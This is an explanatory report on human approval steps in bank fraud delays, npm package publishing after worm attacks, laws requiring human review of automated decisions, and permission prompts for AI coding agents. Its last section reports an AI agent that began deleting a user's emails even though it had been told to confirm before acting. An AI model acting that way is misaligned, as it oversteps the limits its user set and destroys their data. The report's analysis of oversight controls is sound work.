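Most payments arrive in seconds, but the law already let a bank take until the end of the next business day to complete them. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, allow the bank to take longer if it suspects fraud. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised and the recipient did not initiate.

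Suppose that a customer orders a £9,000 payment to a builder on a Thursday morning and the bank's software flags it. The bank must then do the following:

1. By the end of Friday, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. A general worry about large payments would presumably not be enough.
2. Also by the end of Friday, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
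3. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or another relevant person and find out whether it should make the payment. It may not wait longer than this requires.
4. By the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order, the delay must end.

The bank must also pay any charges and interest the customer owes because of the delay, such as a builder's £40 late fee, even if it never makes the payment. The regulations cover only charges and interest, so a customer who loses a house purchase because of a delayed deposit could not use them to recover that larger loss.

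This is closer to a restored approval than to a simple waiting period, with a bank employee now acting as the second person who checks the customer. The bank must make enquiries and may not just wait in the hope that the customer reconsiders. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to victims directly to break the fraudster's "spell".

Financial crime law already required receiving banks to delay incoming payments in certain circumstances, so the Government did not extend the new power to those payments, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2024).

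Nobody has published how often banks use the new power. According to the same statement, the FCA would discuss reporting requirements with firms so that it could monitor whether they used delays proportionately. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many times banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud this had interrupted. The Treasury minister Rachel Blake replied that her department did not collect this data (Blake (2026), in *Payments*).

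The delay power was outside the 2026 evaluation's remit, so the evaluation does not fill the gap. The refund rules gave banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, and the delay power, which took effect only 23 days later, gave them time to do so. Both may therefore have contributed to the fall in fraud.

### Legitimate payments held up

Even very accurate software will flag many more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 60 percent of the fraudulent payments and one in 1,000 of the legitimate ones. The bank then holds 600 fraudulent payments and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 17 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one.

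Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens during the delay. If each fraud would cost £1,000 and staff convince half of the 600 victims not to pay, the delays prevent £300,000 of losses, or £30 for each legitimate payment delayed, before counting the staff's time. Most people would accept less than £30 for a day's delay to a transfer between friends, but a company that cannot pay its staff on time would not. If better data cut wrong flags to one in 5,000, the bank would delay only about 2,000 legitimate payments, and the delays would be worthwhile if they cost customers up to £150 each.

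Banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on how many payments they held, how many of those were legitimate or how long payments took, so the extent of the delays remains guesswork. One firm admitted it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments after the refund rules came in, but had since become quicker at resolving them and flagged fewer genuine ones.

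The indirect signs are mildly encouraging. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12 percent in the first year of the refund rules, and the ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. But people may keep using a service that annoys them, and many will not bother to complain about a payment that arrives a day late.

Payment delays and account freezes also affect some customers more than others. One firm was particularly concerned about businesses, whose payments tend to be larger and may be for wages, supplies or property. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which reviews the Government's impact assessments, noted that delays could affect small businesses disproportionately, though these businesses would also benefit from less fraud. A consumer organisation described how account freezes harmed a fraud victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking.

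The benefits are no better documented. The industry says it prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That ratio is correct only if the losses counted are those from unauthorised fraud (£0.70 billion). Including push-payment losses would lower it to about 57p. An undated UK Finance paper says the association does not collect figures on prevented push-payment fraud, so the £1.68 billion probably leaves it out.

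The FCA could settle much of this by asking each bank how many payments it held, how many of those turned out to be fraudulent, how many legitimate ones it released and after how long, and how many customers insisted on paying and later reported a fraud. The last figure would show how often the bank's conversation with the customer fails to prevent fraud.

### Two approvers and one false email

Companies often require two people to approve a payment, but this offers little protection against business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier or senior manager. Suppose a criminal uses a supplier's account to send a company a genuine-looking invoice for £60,000, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk enters the new account number. The finance manager checks the payment against the invoice, finds that every detail matches,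 and approves the payment.

Both employees followed the procedure. The manager checked whether the clerk had copied the invoice correctly, which would catch a typing error or a dishonest clerk, but the invoice itself was false. The two employees shared a blind spot, like the two checkers in the earlier calculation. Even if their judgements were independent, an email that fools each of them 80 percent of the time would get past both 64 percent of the time.

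A check helps if it uses information that the criminal does not control. The manager could telephone the supplier on a number that the company already had, not the one on the invoice. The payee-name check uses the receiving bank's records. It takes a few seconds and would probably flag the £60,000 payment unless the criminal had opened an account in a similar name. Not every large payer uses it. In March 2026 the Treasury told MPs that it would review which government departments needed such checks (Dunton, 2026, *Departments’ use of banking-style anti-fraud checks set for review*).

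The refund rules help few of the companies that have two approvers, because they cover only businesses with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A larger company bears the loss unless its bank chooses to help or the law makes someone else liable. The power to delay payments applies to customers of any size, but not to payments abroad.

Businesses seem to recover a smaller share of their losses than individuals. Banks returned £354.3 million of the push-payment losses in 2025, according to Seers of Reuters. About £320 million of this went to personal customers, who had lost £500 million. Businesses and other organisations therefore got back roughly £34 million of the £76 million they lost, or about 45 percent, compared with 64 percent for individuals. These figures cover every kind of push-payment fraud, so they do not show how much of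 the business loss came from false emails.

### Who makes the decision

With a payee-name check, the bank tells the customer whether the name they entered matches the account, and the customer decides whether to pay. The check causes honest customers little inconvenience when the names match. However, a fraudster who has won the customer's trust can explain a mismatch away, for example by saying that the account belongs to the company's accountant.

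With a delay, software chooses which payments to question and the bank decides whether to go ahead. Some firms told Frontier Economics they had moved from simple limits on value to analysis of the customer, the amount and the type of fraud. This makes it harder for a fraudster to stay just under a known limit. It also lets a bank treat customers differently. One firm said it concentrated on older people with large balances and little experience of technology, to spare everybody else. Losses may well be concentrated in this group, but its careful members have to answer more questions than younger customers who are reckless.

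The regulations do not specify whether a person or a program must establish the grounds for suspicion, but they require the bank to explain its reasons to the customer. This is difficult if the bank has only a score from a model. Telling the customer "this account opened on Tuesday and has already received nine payments from strangers" gives them information to weigh against the fraudster's story.

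Refunds influence all these decisions. A bank that bears half of the loss from a fraud, but only a small part of the harm from delaying an honest payment, has a reason to delay too many honest payments. Which?'s *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected* supported the delay power but warned banks not to impede legitimate payments. The duty to pay charges and interest discourages needless delays, though a customer whose payment is merely late usually has neither to claim. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult formally on its refund policy in December 2026. It will then have two years of claims to examine, but no count of the honest payments banks held unless banks start reporting them.

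## Software packages: human approval restored before release

In May 2026 npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, began letting publishers require a person's approval before each new release becomes available. Many projects had automated their releases so that nobody had to approve them. npm brought back the approval step after criminals repeatedly used this automation to publish malicious code under the names of trusted projects. People who install the code have mostly been given a delay before new releases are installed, rather than an approval step.

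### Two decisions that automation removed

A package is code that other programs can reuse, and a registry stores packages and supplies them to anyone who asks. Packages often depend on other packages. According to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, a modern JavaScript program pulls in hundreds or thousands of packages, most of which its developers never review or even see.

The maintainer of a package decides whether to publish it. A maintainer who publishes by hand can be required to pass a two-factor check, such as entering a password and touching a physical key. An automated build pipeline cannot touch a key, so the maintainer gives it a token, a string of characters that lets it act as the maintainer. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026) describes the traditional practice as creating a token, often with broad permissions,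 putting it in the pipeline and forgetting about it. The pipeline can then publish new versions by itself, and so can anyone who steals the token.

A package's user, usually another developer, decides whether to adopt a new version. Dependency bots such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new versions and open a pull request, a proposed change that the developer can accept ("merge") or refuse. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), a study of Dependabot, 19 survey respondents wanted the bot to merge some updates automatically if certain conditions were met, and 29 wanted it to group updates, which would leave people more time for the unsafe ones. The survey did not measure how many projects use automatic merging or how many bad updates it lets in.

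A project's tests are a poor defence against malware, even though passing them is a natural condition for automatic merging. The packages in a February 2026 attack still did the job of the tools they imitated, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), so ordinary tests would probably have passed. Malicious code also often runs during installation, so the machine testing an update may run it before a developer reviews the pull request. Refusing the request then keeps the code out of the product but cannot take back any passwords stolen from the test machine.

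AI coding agents skip the user's decision even more often. Based on a few dozen organisations, the security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026).

### Worms that publish themselves

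npm changed its rules after attacks by worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. In 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud first infected packages through compromised maintainer accounts. It stole tokens from the computers of people who installed those packages, then used the tokens to infect more packages. A second wave that year stole a wider range of credentials and was harder to detect, according to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security*. GitHub, which owns npm, also warned that attackers can keep stolen tokens for weeks or months before using them.

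The attacks continued in 2026. In March, criminals compromised Axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads and 174,000 dependent packages, according to figures quoted by ReversingLabs. In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of web-development tools. They got their own code to run inside TanStack's release pipeline and published with the pipeline's identity, without stealing any npm tokens (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages*, 2026).

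In another attack that month, the attacker used a single maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, many of them from a family of charting tools called AntV. Almost all the versions came out within 22 minutes, or about one every two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). No registry could have relied on people to notice and respond at that speed.

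The ChainDrop attack in August 2026 used both a hijacked pipeline and stolen tokens. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a package with over 150 million weekly downloads, and added malicious code to its main version. Expel's *ChainDrop* describes how the project's pipeline then published the malicious code automatically.

Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the morning. At 09:08 UTC, someone using the hijacked account, possibly its real owner, posted a public comment warning people not to merge or publish anything until someone had investigated. The release did not need anyone's approval, so the pipeline published the malicious version at 09:35, 27 minutes after the warning.

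The worm infected 444 packages across 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours, according to the security company StepSecurity. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a lower count of over 1,300 versions.

### Replacing tokens with a short-lived identity

npm first tried to make stolen tokens less useful. It stopped issuing "classic" tokens, which were long-lived and widely reused, in November 2025 and revoked the existing ones on 9 December. Their replacements have narrower permissions, and those that can publish last at most 90 days. But according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), maintainers could still let a token bypass two-factor authentication for automated work. ChainDrop looked for tokens of this kind eight months later.

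npm's move off classic tokens was hard on maintainers. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, reports that some had to log in again every two hours just to install private packages, until npm extended the limit to 12 hours. The command-line tool for managing the new tokens came out the day the old ones stopped working.

npm wanted maintainers to move to trusted publishing, which removes the stored token altogether. The Python registry PyPI introduced the method in 2023 and npm adopted it in July 2025. It works like this:

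1. The maintainer tells npm which code repository and which release workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. npm compares the statement with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

With trusted publishing, a thief who searches the project's computers the next day will find no publishing token. But trusted publishing proves only that a release came from the right pipeline. The malicious packages in the TanStack attack came from the right pipeline and carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how they were built.

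npm also had a flaw in how it identified the pipeline. It recorded each repository by name, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could sometimes claim the old name and publish the package. Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw before GitHub announced a fix in October 2026.

These weaknesses help explain why the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, did not recommend trusted publishing for critical packages. According to Gooding, the foundation was also concerned that npm did not enforce two-factor authentication when a trusted pipeline published a package.

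### Staged publishing

Staged publishing requires a maintainer to approve a package before anyone can install it. The pipeline still builds the package, but npm holds it in a queue, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* explains. Uploading to the queue does not require a second factor. npm scans the package for malware, and since September 2026 the approval button has stayed disabled until the scan is complete. A maintainer can download and inspect the package, then reject it or approve it with two-factor authentication.

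An attacker who has taken over the pipeline therefore also needs the maintainer's second factor or must trick the maintainer into approving the release. The table compares this with trusted publishing alone.

| What the attacker controls | Trusted publishing alone | Staged publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen publishing token | Stops the attack if the maintainer has removed all such tokens | Stops it if the token can only stage releases |
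| The release pipeline | Does not stop it | Stops it unless the maintainer approves the release |
| Code hidden in a release the maintainer expects | Does not stop it | Stops it only if the maintainer finds the code |
| The maintainer's npm account and second factor | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

By default, maintainers do not have to use any of this. In September 2026, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* recommended that they limit trusted pipelines to staging, and made direct publishing opt-in for each configuration. Two weeks later, npm introduced tokens that can stage a new version but not publish it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens still need careful protection because they can change other things about a package, such as the labels that point users to a particular version.

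npm plans to go further in January 2027, when tokens that bypass two-factor authentication should lose the ability to publish directly. This would probably have slowed ChainDrop, which spread with such tokens. It will not put a person into every release, because a trusted pipeline will still be able to publish directly if the maintainer allows it. ChainDrop and the TanStack attack both began with a hijacked pipeline, so the new rule would leave that route open at projects that choose it.

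npm already requires human approval for a narrower set of actions. Since the end of July 2026, a person has had to pass a two-factor check to create a token, add a maintainer or change who may publish a package. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), a thief could previously make these changes with a leaked token and take over the account. The changes are rare compared with releases, so the check adds little work, and it helps prevent an attacker from gaining lasting control.

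### Who will use it

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing immediately, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* reports. Others replied that it helps only if maintainers use it, and asked whether npm should make it the default.

It is not clear how many packages use staged or trusted publishing. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes them as "opt-in and unevenly adopted" but gives no figures. GitHub could count the packages that use each feature, but it does not seem to have published the numbers.

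Adoption may be slow because maintainers, many of them volunteers, do the approving, while most of the damage falls on the people who install the package. In the earlier calculation, whether an approval was worthwhile depended heavily on who bears the loss. A maintainer who releases one package a week and spends a minute on each approval would spend less than an hour a year, which many would accept for the sake of their users. But a maintainer who updates 300 packages together would spend five hours on each round, unless the tools allow approval in bulk.

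According to Gooding, Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, wants npm to ask for extra verification only when a release departs from a project's usual pattern, for example because it comes from an unusual location. Zakas compares this to credit card fraud detection. His proposal would spare the maintainer of 300 packages most of the five hours, but an attacker who imitated the project's normal releases would avoid the check.

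### What a maintainer's approval shows

npm calls the purpose of the approval "proof-of-presence", meaning that a human took part in the release and proved who they were. This is a more modest aim than maker-checker. A single developer or a small team maintains most npm packages, so the person who approves a release is often the one who wrote the code. They are unlikely to catch their own mistakes, and they can certainly approve their own malware.

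Approval can still stop an outsider from publishing a release, because even a maintainer who never looks inside a package may notice a release they did not start. The owner of the account used in the AntV attack would have had hundreds of these to notice. Noticing one is much easier than finding an error in a payment or a piece of code.

Human approval fails when an attacker adds code to a release that the maintainer is expecting. A maintainer who has just finished version 3.2 and sees it in the queue will probably approve it without checking it. GitHub has pointed out that a published package can differ from the source code its developers reviewed, because the build process transforms it. To catch the added code, the maintainer would have to examine the finished package, which may be difficult to read. Software could help by rebuilding the package on a separate machine and comparing the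 two copies, though some packages do not come out identical each time they are built.

The approval is also only as secure as the approver's account. When a maintainer of a high-impact package changes their email address or uses a recovery code, npm freezes the account for 72 hours so that the real owner can object. Critics quoted by InfoQ thought three days was too short for someone who is ill or travelling. One described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which could have let them reset the password. An author who no longer uses that address may not notice a warning, however long the freeze lasts.

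Some critics would prefer authors to sign their packages with a key that only they hold, as they say Linux distributions have long done. Another commenter replied that distributions are safer mainly because few people can release updates and users receive them after a delay. The commenter argued that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages just as it signs good ones. That objection is strongest when authors keep the key on the build system. If they keep it on a separate device and use it for each release, signing works much like the two-factor approval that npm chose.

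### Waiting before installing

The main new safeguard for users is a waiting period. Starting with version 11, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, blocks any package version less than 24 hours old by default. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update. npm and Python's pip also added delay settings early in 2026, according to Willison. In October, GitHub announced a package firewall that lets large companies block brand-new versions and set their own delay, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026).

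These tools work only if someone finds the malware before the wait ends. According to pnpm's announcement of its setting, the registry removes most malicious versions within an hour. The ChainDrop releases took longer to remove. At 11:16 UTC, Snyk (2026), a security company, found that eight of the 11 malicious releases it had identified were still labelled as the latest version. In Datadog's timeline, only one of the 11 came out after 10:15, so at least seven of the eight had been available for more than an hour. A 24-hour wait allows much more time than that.

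The engineer William Woodruff, who helped to popularise waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day wait would therefore have protected against those eight. The sample probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because nobody can measure how long an attack lasted until somebody has found it.

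*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes the kind of attack that such a sample can miss. Attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023, but the press did not report the campaign until October 2026, and no practical waiting period lasts three years. However, 40,000 downloads is few by npm's standards. At its average rate, keyv gets that many in under three minutes. Waiting seems to work best for popular packages, where many people are looking for problems and an undetected attack would do the most damage.

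Attackers can also adapt by delaying their malware. On most computers, part of the malware in the February 2026 attack waited 48 to 96 hours after installation before it ran. A researcher who installed it and watched for a day would have missed that part, and users with a 24-hour wait might then have installed it. But the first part began stealing keys within seconds, which the researcher could have noticed. A researcher who read the code instead could have found both parts.

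Waiting also delays good updates, including those that repair security flaws. Dependabot exempts security updates from its three-day wait, but this works only if someone has identified the update as a security fix. If a maintainer repairs a flaw without announcing it, users stay exposed for the whole wait. A staged rollout of an urgent update involves the same trade-off.

The settings can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project whose automatic updates failed their checks because they included caniuse-lite, a package with a new version almost every day. pnpm lets users exempt packages by name, which would solve the problem but also admit a malicious version of an exempted package on the day it came out.

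npm restored one actual approval on the user's side. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). ChainDrop relied on such a script a month later, so people who had upgraded and kept the default had some protection. Unlike staged publishing, this approval applies unless the user turns it off. But several popular packages need their scripts, and a developer who faces a long list of requests may simply approve them all.

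### Relying on others to find the attack

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* presents the main principled objection to waiting: users who wait rely on other people to install the new version first and discover the problem. If only victims discovered malware and everyone waited a day, the first victims would appear a day later and nobody would gain anything.

The objection is weaker if researchers can find malware without waiting for victims. In the ChainDrop attack, Datadog found the malicious change in keyv's public code, and Snyk compared the published packages without installing them. If researchers found 80 percent of malicious versions this way within a day, a 24-hour wait would protect users from those versions even if everybody waited. The other 20 percent would still reach users a day later.

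In *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), the blogger insanitybit thought waiting periods were easy but doubted that they were a real solution. InfoQ reports that by August 2026 a commenter with the same name was defending them because they give scanners time to work and do not depend on up-to-date detection rules.

npm itself now scans packages before releasing them, which could find some malware without making users wait. GitHub lists this feature under 28 July 2026, a week before ChainDrop, so either the scan missed the worm's first releases or it did not yet cover them. If npm published how many malicious versions its scans block and how long the rest stay available, users could choose a waiting period on better evidence than ten past attacks.

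## Laws that require a person to decide

Governments and companies also use software to make decisions about individuals, such as whether someone owes money, can have an operation or should lose their job. A wrong decision mostly harms that individual, so the organisation has little financial reason to check it carefully. Legislators have therefore sometimes required a person to decide. Some of these laws require that person to consider the case, while others don't rule out signing off on the software's decision without considering it.

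### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to have staff decide whether people had been overpaid benefits. It compared the income recipients declared with what their employers had told the tax office, and picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The department did not raise a debt until this review was finished. This description comes from the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, as quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

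Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, removed the officer from most cases. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's software prompted recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and raised a debt for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

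Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would record the student as having earned money while on benefits and issue a demand to repay benefits the student was entitled to. The student might need payslips from five years earlier to disprove the debt.

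The pilot suggested that about 60 percent of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went ahead. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Its officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

Some staff saw the errors but could not correct them. In January 2017 a whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence recipients or employers had already supplied. The department introduced a manual check around that time, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. A Senate committee later heard of a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery should have paused during an appeal. Staff confirmed that her record showed this but could not override the software, according to the extract on barnoldlaw (2022).

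In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and a Federal Court case that month ended with a ruling against such a debt. The government settled a class action the following year. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme was supposed to save billions but cost A$565 million, according to *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023).

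Restoring the officers to every case would have been impractical, because the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and reviewing them all would have taken the officers 43 years at the old rate. But the Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money people actually owed. The department could have kept the officers for the largest discrepancies and left most of the others alone.

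The Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not comply with social security law. An officer who only confirmed the arithmetic would have approved unlawful debts, so even a check on every debt would have prevented them only if officers could reject the method.

The first replacement was a stricter standard of evidence. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* reports that the department planned to keep using averages but add "proof points". For automated decisions, the Royal Commission later recommended a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, algorithms that outside experts can examine, and a body to audit the decisions. These recommendations do not require a person to approve each decision either. The government accepted all the Commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt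 Scheme*, but it promised only to consider the audit body and a new legal framework (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

Robodebt therefore fits the correction view, but the correction was slow and consisted mostly of substitute controls. The law professor Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

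### Health insurance denials

In the United States, the dispute has been about people signing off on decisions without reviewing them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, inexpensive procedures and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Even so, a patient could have to pay the bill.

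California's insurers denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The state passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act that September, and it took effect in January 2025. The act, California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity.

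That requirement would not have stopped batch signing. The California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 1120*, shows that state law already gave these decisions to qualified clinicians. The bill's more useful addition is that the clinician must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. A denial also cannot be based solely on an algorithm's conclusion.

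The law requires a clinician's review only when an insurer denies or changes treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still approve treatment without a clinician, which limits the number of reviews and concentrates them on the decisions most likely to hurt patients. The law also doesn't require a clinician to review a claim that an insurer refuses because the policy excludes the treatment.

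### Dismissals in California

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have regulated software in most employment decisions. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

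From July 2027, a Californian employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output.

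National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer finds in the employee's file that they are on protected leave, so the employer cannot dismiss them because of the flag.

The law requires more than a signature, but it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data the software used. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm the absences and miss the leave. In June 2026 the bill still called for an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), but the final text does not.

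Another weakness is that the law does not define "primarily", so an employer could claim that a score was only one of several factors. The law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $60 of a manager's time, the penalty alone makes the review worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is above 12 percent. Courts can strengthen the incentive by awarding punitive damages and legal fees, but the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to bring the case. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves. The law covers only employees, whereas the vetoed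 bill included independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### The GDPR and the UK's relaxation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of a loan is an example. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

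According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a lender's refusals still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 if a clerk merely clicks "confirm" on each one. The guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The UK inherited Article 22 and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, contest the result and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

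The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This writes the requirement for real consideration into law, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The relaxation also gives firms less reason to employ a nominal approver, because they can now admit that software made the decision.

The drawback is that a person may get involved only after someone complains. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5,000 applicants and one in ten asks for a review. Even if reviewers correct every mistake they see, 4,500 people remain wrongly refused. Robodebt's victims could object too, but many no longer had the documents they needed.

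### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The article mostly requires that people be able to intervene, so a firm can comply without having anyone approve each decision.

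Remote biometric identification, which includes picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the uses where a false match is most serious.

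The second person helps much less if the same thing, such as a blurred photograph, misleads both people, as in the earlier calculation with two checkers. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who has already seen its answer.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

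### How to check that someone considered the case

A signature or a log entry is easy to produce under any of these laws. Other evidence is harder to fake:

| Rule | What the person must do | Evidence that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| California, insurance denials | Review the patient's records | Time with the records open, compared with the number of denials signed |
| California, dismissals | Corroborate the software's output | A written reason that cites evidence the software did not have |
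| GDPR and UK Act, when a firm claims human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Cases in which the reviewer changed the outcome, and why |
| EU AI Act, general rule | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Drills in which the overseer has to detect a fault and stop it |
| EU AI Act, biometric matches | Verify the match separately | Each person's answer, recorded before they see the other's |

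Dividing a reviewer's working time by the number of decisions reveals the worst cases. A doctor who signs 1,000 denials in a seven-hour day has about 25 seconds for each, which is too little to review a medical history. But spending longer does not prove that the doctor read the history. Reversal counts are also unreliable, because reviewers who know their reversals are counted can reverse a few decisions at random.

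A better test is to hide the software's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases. Suppose reviewers uphold 98 percent of proposed denials when they see the recommendation, but deny only 70 percent of similar requests without it. The recommendation then changes the result in about 28 percent of cases. Some of those changes may be improvements, since the software can notice things people miss, so an independent expert should examine a sample of them.

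A large insurer could run this test every month. An employer that dismisses three people a year has too few cases for statistics, so an inspector would have to read the three files and ask the reviewer what they looked at.

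## Approval prompts in AI agents

A developer who works with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day. In 2026 the makers of two leading coding agents began letting a second AI model handle most of these approvals.

The language model inside an agent can only produce text. When a developer asks it to repair a failing test, for example, it writes a request to open a file or run a command. An ordinary program around the model checks the request against its permission settings, then either carries it out immediately, refuses it, or shows it to the developer and waits for approval. The model then receives the result and writes its next request.

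The approval check has to be enforced outside the model, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting.

### The usual settings

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, both offer versions of these settings:

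| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The program waits for the user | Delays, and approvals without reading |
| Allow listed actions | Actions on the user's list run, and the rest need approval | One broad entry can allow almost anything |
| Let a second model decide | A separate AI model approves or blocks the action | The model can misjudge what the user wanted |
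| Never ask | The action runs | Only restrictions on the computer itself can stop it |

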